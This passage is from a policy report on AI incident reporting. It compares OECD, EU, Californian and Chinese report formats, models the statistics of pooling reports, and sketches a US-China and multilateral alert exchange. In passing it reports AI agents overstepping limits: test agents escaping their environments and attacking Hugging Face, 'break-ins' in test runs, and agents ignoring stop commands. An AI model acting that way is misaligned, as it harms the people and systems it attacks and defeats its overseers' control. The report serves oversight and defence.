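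Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect on reports of American chatbots encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it. The monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Matches rose almost tenfold, but four cases are too few to show a trend.

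The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its estimated harm count for 2025 came almost entirely from two general stories, one of them about OpenAI's figures on users with suicidal thoughts. The database returned two matches for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and software estimated how many instances of harm each one described. The total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025.

Even an accurate count of news stories would partly measure journalists' interests. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed grows, because other stories get more attention.

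The public record is weakest on causes because it usually lacks the agent logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for investigators. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Any user could see what it wrote, but the public learned the cause, a change to the chatbot's standing instructions, from xAI's disclosure.

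### From raw counts to trends

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to use these imperfect records. The analyst first writes a precise question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using company figures, surveys and expert judgement where the databases are too thin. The results place the question in one of four categories:

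- escalating, if harm per use is rising and use is steady or rising;
- mitigating, if use is rising but harm per use is steady or falling;
- concentrating, if use is falling but harm per use is steady or rising;
- receding, if harm per use is falling and use is steady or falling.

If the evidence is too weak to tell, or both trends are flat, the question counts as unclassifiable.

For the chatbots, they estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024, and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The trend counts as mitigating because the share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, even though the number of conversations with bad responses rose by about 1.6 million.

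The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots. When the researchers allowed for this uncertainty in a simulation, "mitigating" got 59% of the weight, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. They could not classify two of their other cases, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report how often they try and fail.

All of this depends on people applying labels in the same way, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Mengesha and colleagues compared their software's labels with those of a human panel on two questions. The software differed from the people about as much as the people differed from one another. The researchers treat this result as a sanity check because the sample was so small.

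A larger test would not cost much. Officials in Lisbon, Sacramento and Chengdu could each code the same 100 reports in their own language and compare the results. They would have to account for agreement by chance, since two officials who each label 80% of reports "serious" at random would agree 68% of the time.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

The OECD has also designed a common format for incident reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, its scheme for classifying AI systems and its portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others. Seven of the resulting 29 are compulsory:

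- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, from hazard through serious hazard, incident and serious incident to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The date, the country, and the product's name and version are all optional. A short compulsory list makes reporting easier for members of the public, but it means a report can be complete without identifying the product. A Chilean hospital could do very little with such a report. Perset and colleagues let countries make more criteria compulsory, and the date, country, and product details would be the obvious ones to add.

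The options for how the AI system relates to the incident are broad. The system can be the direct cause, a contributing factor or a safeguard that failed to act. The cause can also be human error, a breach of the law, or "overreliance and intentional misuse". The last option groups a doctor who trusts a wrong recommendation with someone who uses facial recognition to spy on people. A database should record these separately because hospitals can address the first through training, while the second is a matter for the police.

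The AI Incident Database's own schemes are more detailed in some respects. One, from CSET, has 70 criteria, mostly about harm. Another has 18, covering the system's goals, its methods and the technical cause of failure. The OECD's format covers only whether the incident involved the training data, the model or several interacting systems, in three optional questions. Its options for exposure data range from "pilot project" to "widespread deployment", which are too coarse for calculating a rate.

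Perset and colleagues planned to test the format by letting people submit reports to the monitor. According to the OECD's methodology page, that process is still under development. The page also lists court rulings and regulators' decisions as future additions, so for now the monitor contains official findings only if the press covers them.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice announcing the draft form for high-risk systems, the EU aims to align its reporting with the OECD's monitor and common format. The form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), covers some points more fully than the OECD's format, such as when the provider detected the incident and what it thinks the root causes were. It has no fields for the system's autonomy, its permissions or the amount of use.

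It also has fields for a lot number and a "manufacturer awareness date", which suggests the Commission adapted it from a form for physical products. A model that runs as an online service has no lot number. Providers of the most powerful models use a separate form, which the Commission published on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

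### One fault on three forms

Suppose that in March 2028, a faulty update causes an ambulance-dispatching AI agent to send crews to the wrong addresses and ignore commands to stop. Two patients in Lisbon and one in Sacramento suffer serious injuries. In Chengdu, the service fails for 120,000 people.

A Lisbon company that built the local system on a Californian developer's model files the EU's form for high-risk systems. The developer reports to California, and the Chengdu operator, which runs a downloaded copy of the model, reports to the CAC. The table compares their reports with the main OECD criteria, based on Counsel Stack's description of what the California report contains and CBL Translations' description of the Chinese one.

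| OECD criterion | EU form | Californian report | Chinese report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (compulsory) | No field | No field | No field |
| Description (compulsory) | Failure, effects and likely cause | Short, plain statement | Nature, impact and scale |
| Link to the AI system (compulsory) | Within the description | Within the reasons for reporting | Within the preliminary analysis of causes |
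| Submitter (compulsory) | Role and contact details | Not on the law's list | Organisation involved |
| Supporting material (compulsory) | No field | No field | Leads for investigators |
| Severity (compulsory) | Always "serious" | Always "critical" | "Relatively large" |
| Harm type (compulsory) | Harm to a person's health | Within the reasons for reporting | Within the description of impact |
| Date | Start, end and detection | Date of the incident | Detection or occurrence |
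| Country | Portugal | No field | Place in China |
| Product and version | Yes | No field | Basic information about the system |
| Action taken | Yes | No field | Yes |
| Steps to reproduce | No field | No field | No field |

The descriptions and dates transfer easily, and a clerk could write the titles. But only the Lisbon report is sure to contain the version number, so a search for the faulty update might find only one of the three cases. The Chinese report might not mention AI, because the operator could truthfully write only "software failure".

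The common format has no specific field for the answers to some questions, so they can only go under "additional information", where they are hard to search. These questions include the EU's about whether the provider's risk assessment is still adequate, California's about internal use, and China's about who was responsible.

Other answers seem to match but don't:

- "Major" can mean two different Chinese grades. CBL Translations uses it for the lowest grade that operators must report. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* calls that grade "significant" and uses "major" for the next one up.
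- The EU form asks for the number of "users affected". The users of a dispatch system are the dispatchers, whereas the OECD wants the number of people affected, which includes the patients.
- What EU law treats as indirect harm, such as a doctor's mistake after bad advice from an AI system, counts as overreliance in the OECD's format.
- CBL Translations lists "environmental protection at the incident site" among the contents of a Chinese report. This almost certainly means preserving the scene for investigators, but a program that matches keywords could file it as environmental harm.

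Summaries of the law can introduce errors too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the last item in a Californian report as whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model. Under the statute, the item covers only internal use, so an analyst using the summary would record "yes" for the ambulance case when the correct answer is "no". A pooled database should therefore keep each original term, untranslated, next to the common code.

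### How much sooner pooled reports reveal a fault

Suppose three countries each receive an average of one report a month under a certain code, and each raises an alarm if it receives five. A new fault in a widely used model then adds an average of two reports a month in each country.

The calculation assumes that the reports follow a Poisson distribution, meaning they arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k reports in a month is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. With the fault present, each country averages three reports a month and has an 18% chance of receiving at least five. The chance that none of the three countries receives five or more is 0.815³, or 54%, so at least one raises the alarm in about 46% of months.

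If the countries pool their reports, they expect three a month without the fault and nine with it. An alarm set at eight reports goes off in about 68% of months with the fault. Pooling helps because the fault adds six reports to the total, while the normal total varies randomly by only about 1.7 times as much as a single country's count. The comparison is fair because the false alarm rates are nearly the same, about 1.1% of months for the three separate alarms together and 1.2% for the pooled one.

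The table shows what happens to the two methods under less favourable conditions, if nobody changes the alarm levels.

| Situation | At least one national alarm (5 reports) | Pooled alarm (8 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| No new fault | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Fault in all three countries, consistent labels | 46% | 68% |
| One country files the fault under a different code | 46% | 40% |
| Staff in all three countries misfile a quarter of the fault's reports | 29% | 48% |
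| Half of all reports never arrive | 5% | 9% |
| Fault in only one country | 19% | 13% |

Different national codes weaken the case for pooling the most. In the third row, each country's own alarm still works because its staff label the fault consistently and its own code has the usual one background report. But the pooled alarm misses the two extra reports from a country that uses a different code, and becomes less likely to go off than the national alarms. Careless labelling within every country makes both methods less effective, so pooling keeps most of its lead.

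Under-reporting makes both methods nearly useless at these alarm levels. The countries can recover some of the loss by lowering the levels, because under-reporting also reduces the number of background reports. With national alarms at four reports and the pooled alarm at six, the chance of detecting the fault rises to 18% with national alarms and 30% with pooling, and both false alarm rates are about 0.5%. But the countries would have to know that half the reports were missing, or at least notice that background reports had fallen.

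Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If the pool contained every event twice, four ordinary events would reach the alarm threshold of eight, and the false alarm rate would rise from 1.2% to 35%. News stories also break the assumption of independence, because one dramatic case sends journalists looking for more. The calculation therefore suits official reports with a shared case number much better than it suits the OECD's monitor.

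Pooling also hides local faults, such as a bad translation that affects only Portuguese hospitals, because the other countries' background reports dilute the signal. Countries that pool their reports should also keep their national alarms running, even though these can produce false alarms in up to about 2.3% of months for each code.

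## Setting up an exchange of AI incident reports between governments

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI, and Singapore had proposed a trial exchange for learning from incidents. Several researchers would work on national reporting rules first, because governments cannot share reports that nobody filed.

### The US and Chinese incident channel

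US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a US-China channel for AI incident alerts to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the channel would carry notices of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but that Bessent did not explain how it would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately accept the proposal.

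Five days later, at the end of President Xi's state visit, the White House announced an agreement, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. They are almost identical, but the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", while China kept the usual term, "AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

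If American officials come to use "SI" only for the most capable models, they may not expect a call about an ordinary scheduling agent that has shut down a port, though this may be only a disagreement over a name.

The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the American statement and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one. Separately, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side has explained which channel an official should use if a military AI system makes a dangerous mistake.

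Such a mistake may already have happened. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst's chatbot reportedly concluded that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were in the air before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, retells CNN's story and suggests that it led to the channel, because CNN published it two days before Bessent's proposal. The timing is weak evidence, because Lim and Kok note that the two governments had discussed an AI dialogue in May, and neither has linked the channel to the ship.

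### What the two governments have not settled

Bessent described the channel again in a speech on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. Bessent also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

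In September the threshold for an alert was a threat to national security, and in November it was a "serious" incident. The November threshold could cover far more, such as a faulty agent that injures hospital patients in both countries. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that each government would warn the other about incidents involving its own models. That works for a model that an American company runs on its own servers. But if an American company downloads a Chinese model, retrains it and loses control of it, each government could reasonably expect the other to issue the warning.

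Public statements leave these questions open too:

- who decides that an incident is serious enough;
- which office in each country answers, and at what hours;
- what the first message must contain;
- what the recipient should do next.

Huxiu reports that China wants equal treatment and does not want Washington to set the threshold alone. It also notes that Treasury Secretary Bessent leads for the United States, while China has not clearly said who would take the calls. A finance ministry is an unusual choice for handling urgent technical alerts, so Bessent probably leads because the proposal came out of trade talks.

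The most detailed Chinese agenda comes from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a state media account. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the countries first agree on how to grade risks, including which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control. They would then decide which events to report, how quickly, what information to include, and what should happen to a side that fails to report. That last item goes further than anything Bessent has described. However, the list is the account's own, not an official negotiating position.

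### Whether the November talks took place

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but his remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article from a news aggregator, reports a broader agreement on AI safety but gives no terms. Trump opposed global AI rules at the summit, while Xi asked for joint work on AI's security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

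The expert dialogue promised in the September statements is separate from the presidents' meetings. As of 17 November, the governments had still not announced a date for it. A week later, a caption on Gilad Abiri's column for the Chinese outlet Caixin still described the dialogue as scheduled for November. It is unclear whether it took place before the month ended, and there is no public sign that the channel is working. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

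### Singapore's pilot for failures and near misses

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a different kind of exchange on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting on frontier AI safety that Norway and Finland hosted for the European Commission and 22 countries. Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures and near misses. Many of these don't have to be reported under existing rules.

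The pilot would begin with a common set of incident categories and an agreed list of details to record, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Participants would then look for a secure way to collect and exchange the reports, find out what goes wrong, and only then consider a wider framework. Small groups of interested countries could each develop one part.

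This would let staff at the Portuguese hospital report that an agent ignored a command to stop, even if a nurse caught the wrong dose in time. A Chilean hospital could then read about it without waiting for a patient to be hurt. But joining the pilot and using its results would be voluntary, and Wong wants the exchange to respect legitimate security and commercial concerns. Few companies joined the American railways' near-miss scheme, which suggests that relying on goodwill is risky.

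Finland and Norway replied with a joint statement promising more talks, where experts from interested countries would consider ways to make AI safer, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). They gave no timetable and did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

The pilot has some support. On 21 September, Wong endorsed a joint call urging governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. According to AsiaOne, the signatories include the European Commission and 21 other countries. At a closed meeting in Singapore in October, officials from several countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster when AI systems carry out cyberattacks (Ng, 2026, *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster*).

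The international network of AI safety institutes could host the pilot, but its members would need a new mandate to run an incident exchange. The network began in November 2024 with ten members, including Singapore, the EU and the United States but not China. Its founding tasks were research, testing, guidance and wider participation. Its members know how to test models and could help to check a reported failure.

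### Repairing national rules first

If neither California nor the EU requires a report on a break-in during a test, they will have no report to exchange. In September 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations to lawmakers in the EU and the American states for closing such gaps. The right-hand column applies them to exchange between countries.

| GovAI's recommendation | What it could give another country |
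|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | A warning before anybody is hurt |
| Include incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Reports on escaped test agents, without a dispute over whether the law covers tests |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | An account of the cause whose scope the developer did not choose |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | A way for a victim to find out whose agent did the damage |
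| Specify what data developers must keep | Logs that still exist when a foreign investigator asks for them |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Franker accounts, though foreign courts could still use them |
| Require repair plans, check them and share lessons across the industry | A workaround, and some evidence that it works |

Attribution may matter most when an incident crosses borders. Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it, even though the agent came from another American company. A clinic in Lisbon would be even less likely to trace an agent to a test in San Francisco.

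The near-miss recommendation is right in principle but hard to write into law. Anthropic had to review more than 141,000 test runs to find three break-ins. If every refused command counted as a near miss, the few important reports would be hard to find. The American federal guidance offers a usable limit by counting an event as a control near miss only if it posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

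CSET's hybrid model, which combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports, would widen the range of people who report. CSET emphasises reporting to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or professional association. When it surveyed the field in 2024, it found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public. CSET (2025) then worked on mandatory reporting because no federated reporting framework existed. In a federated framework, health, transport and finance agencies could each collect reports in their own field under common rules. An exchange would then need one office in each country to gather these agencies' reports.

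*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a narrower option. It would make reporting compulsory for threats to national security and treat frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like aviation and civilian nuclear power. That would fit the channel between the US and China well. But the proposal covers incidents after deployment, so it might miss an unreleased model that escapes from a test.

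Governments could also begin a global database of AI incidents with a single industry. Finance is a good candidate because its regulators already work together. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates them, published a common format for reporting operational failures such as outages and cyberattacks. Adding a field for the AI model and version would let regulators find banks that had suffered from the same fault. A hospital with an AI failure of its own would gain little from this unless the same model had also failed at a bank and somebody compared the two industries' reports.

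### Seven choices in order

The first decision is which countries to include, because it limits the later ones. An exchange between the United States and China would cover the countries that make the most powerful models and where a misunderstanding could do the most harm, but they also trust each other least. A group of like-minded countries could share more, since the EU may send confidential reports only to regulators with a confidentiality arrangement. Open membership would help Chile, which has no reporting duty but has many hospitals that might run the same agent. A small group can reconcile these aims by sharing detailed reports only among its members and publishing practical warnings.

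Members then need to agree on what triggers a report. A threshold based on harm is easy to apply and keeps the number of reports low, but it would have excluded most of the break-ins of 2026. A trigger based on behaviour, such as an agent ignoring a command to stop, catches problems earlier but depends more on judgement. For urgent warnings, members may only need to ask whether the incident could still hurt somebody in the country receiving the warning. An official can answer that without knowing the cause or the final damage.

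A long form gives investigators more information but takes longer to arrive than a short one, which can reach people while the agent is still running. Medical device codes show how to get both speed and detail, because a reporter can mark the cause as unknown and fill it in later. The product and version should be compulsory as soon as somebody knows them. Each report should also say how confident the sender is, so that people in another country do not treat a guess made in the first hour as an established fact.

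If a regulator receives the reports, it can order a company to act, but companies may tell it less for that reason. Diplomats can prevent a dispute but may not understand an activity log. Computer emergency teams already deal with technical alarms and often know their counterparts abroad, so they are the best choice for urgent messages. However, China's team, CNCERT, has partners with links to the military and the intelligence service, so other countries would have to assume that those partners can read what they send. The case for an independent body, which CSET prefers, is stronger for near misses, because they don't require anyone to order an immediate recall.

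Confidentiality works better when it is set for each field of a report rather than for the whole report, because a hospital needs to know which of an AI system's permissions to switch off even when other details must stay secret. The sender could mark the confidentiality of each field, and the technical explanation could become available later, on a fixed date. Since such a date may discourage some governments from sharing, it should apply only to records meant for learning.

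Under aviation's rule, the country where the harm occurred would lead the investigation. Its government has the strongest reason to find the cause, but only the developer's own government can easily compel the developer to hand over the logs and the model. Most serious cases would therefore suit a joint investigation, in which the country where the harm occurred leads and the developer's country obtains the evidence.

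Feedback takes the least effort of the seven to provide and is the easiest to forget. Authorities that receive a fault report should tell the sender whether they found the same fault, because otherwise the sender has little reason to report again. AI regulators could copy aviation's 90-day deadline for answering safety recommendations, and accept "we checked and found nothing" as an answer.

### A minimal exchange

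The following sketch is analysis, not any government's plan. It separates urgent alerts from records kept for learning, but the same office handles both.

| Choice | Urgent alert | Learning record |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Any government that names a contact, including the United States and China | Governments with a confidentiality arrangement |
| Trigger | Harm that may spread to the recipient's country, or an attack by an agent whose operator is unknown | Control incidents and near misses, in tests as well as in use |
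| Fields | Product and version if known, what the agent is doing, how to stop it, how sure the sender is | The same, plus permissions, safeguards, provisional cause and amount of use |
| Receiver | One technical desk per country, staffed day and night | The same desk |
| Confidentiality | The recipient may give the instructions for stopping the agent to anyone affected | The sender marks each field; the technical explanation becomes public after a year |
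| Investigation | None before the alert goes out | The country where harm occurred leads; the developer's country obtains the logs |
| Feedback | Acknowledgement within two hours | Recipients say within 90 days what they checked or changed |

For a learning record, a developer would have 72 hours after discovering an incident to tell its own country's desk, which would then have 24 hours to inform the other members. National law would have to set the 72-hour deadline, so GovAI's recommendations matter even to a voluntary exchange.

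In the Hugging Face case, the first useful warning sign came on 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that test agents had taken over an internal software store. The American desk would have known by 8 July and the other members by 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Nobody could have warned Hugging Face, because nobody knew it would be the target. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs its own hacking tests, could have checked whether agents could escape its test environments.

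The urgent alert would have been more useful on 16 July, when Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The American desk could have shared the attack's times and technical traces and asked every member to have its developers search their records. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so this request might have saved three or four days. The attack had already ended, but the alert could have helped find any other agents still at large.

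An American official who suspected a Chinese agent could also have put that question to Beijing. A quick denial with a promise to check would have been useful, even if the official didn't fully believe it. After 20 July the exchange would have saved little time, because OpenAI told the public the next day. The learning record would still have needed correcting in late August, when METR revised the first explanation of the agents' aim.

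The same rules would have made a bigger difference in the Medicare case. OpenAI had recorded that break-in by 12 August, so the Australian desk would have heard about it by 16 August at the latest. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 25 days after that deadline. The exchange would not have shortened the weeks-long delay before OpenAI recorded the break-in.

### Objections

Rivals could use the reports, since a description of how an agent escaped from its test environment also suggests how to make another agent escape. Each government also accuses the other's companies or spies of stealing technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The sketch follows that advice for alerts, since the recipient needs to know how to stop an agent but not how its maker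 trained it. Some risk remains, because a workaround such as "block messages in this format" shows a competent attacker where to look. Governments would have to accept that risk when many copies of the agent are already running, and hold back the detail when only one company has the fault.

A government may also stay silent or lie. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Setting up a new line would not oblige anyone to answer it. Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whom EconoTimes also cites, warns that unless governments agree on when to notify each other and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

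An example with invented figures shows how much an alert can help. Suppose agents from American addresses are breaking into a Chinese power company, and Chinese officials see a 20% chance that this is an accident and an 80% chance that it is an attack. They expect Washington to send an alert in 90% of accidents, and to send a false one as cover in 30% of attacks. By Bayes' rule, an alert raises the chance of an accident from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%, so they would still think an attack more likely.

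Suppose the alert includes instructions that actually stop the agents, and that an attacker would share them only 5% of the time. The chance that the incident was an accident rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%. Useful details calm a crisis much more than a phone call does, because the recipient can test them without trusting the sender.

Having a channel can also be dangerous, because officials may take silence as evidence of an attack. In the calculation, if Chinese officials expect an alert in 90% of accidents and receive none, their estimate of the chance of an accident falls from 20% to about 3%. But OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government can't warn of something its own companies haven't noticed. If companies detect only 30% of accidents in time, silence is equally likely after an accident and an attack, and the estimate should stay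 at 20%. The two governments should agree in advance not to treat silence in the first days as evidence either way. A monthly test call would at least confirm that someone answers.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University makes the best case for trying anyway. He told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires the two sides only to recognise shared weaknesses, not to trust each other first. Agreed contacts, classifications and emergency procedures could help them clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. This modest aim doesn't depend on either government reporting everything.

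Companies may report less if they know that their reports will be shared with other governments. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting, which independent auditors could help to detect. Both are necessary, because protection alone would reward a company that files a vague report, and penalties alone would lead companies to involve their lawyers in reporting again. The version sent abroad should still leave out names and opinions about fault. Reports from users, which Wong wants to collect, would also show when a developer had left something out.

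Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies are missing from the US and Chinese plan. Some companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how they use the agreement were unclear. The agreement could get a technical warning from one American developer to another faster than two governments could, but a hospital in Chengdu or Lisbon has no way to take part.

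Anything larger also faces political resistance. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, supports dialogue with China but says that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. A treaty organisation with its own investigators therefore looks out of reach for now, at least with American membership. The alerts in the sketch need only named desks and a few agreed rules, not a treaty. The learning records could begin with willing countries.

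The last objection, that a channel for emergencies may teach nothing, is largely correct. Officials who are trying to stop an agent will not stop to classify its failure, and an alert that works leaves other countries with a blocked product and no explanation. The US and Chinese statements promise a dialogue as well as a channel, but they don't require anyone to discuss past alerts there. Yuyuan Tantian argues that without notifications there will be no record of cases, and without cases nobody can learn how the risks develop. That is a good argument for keeping the alerts, but somebody still has to write up the cause of each incident. A simple rule would require the country that sent an alert to supply a short account of the cause within 60 days, or say that it still doesn't know.
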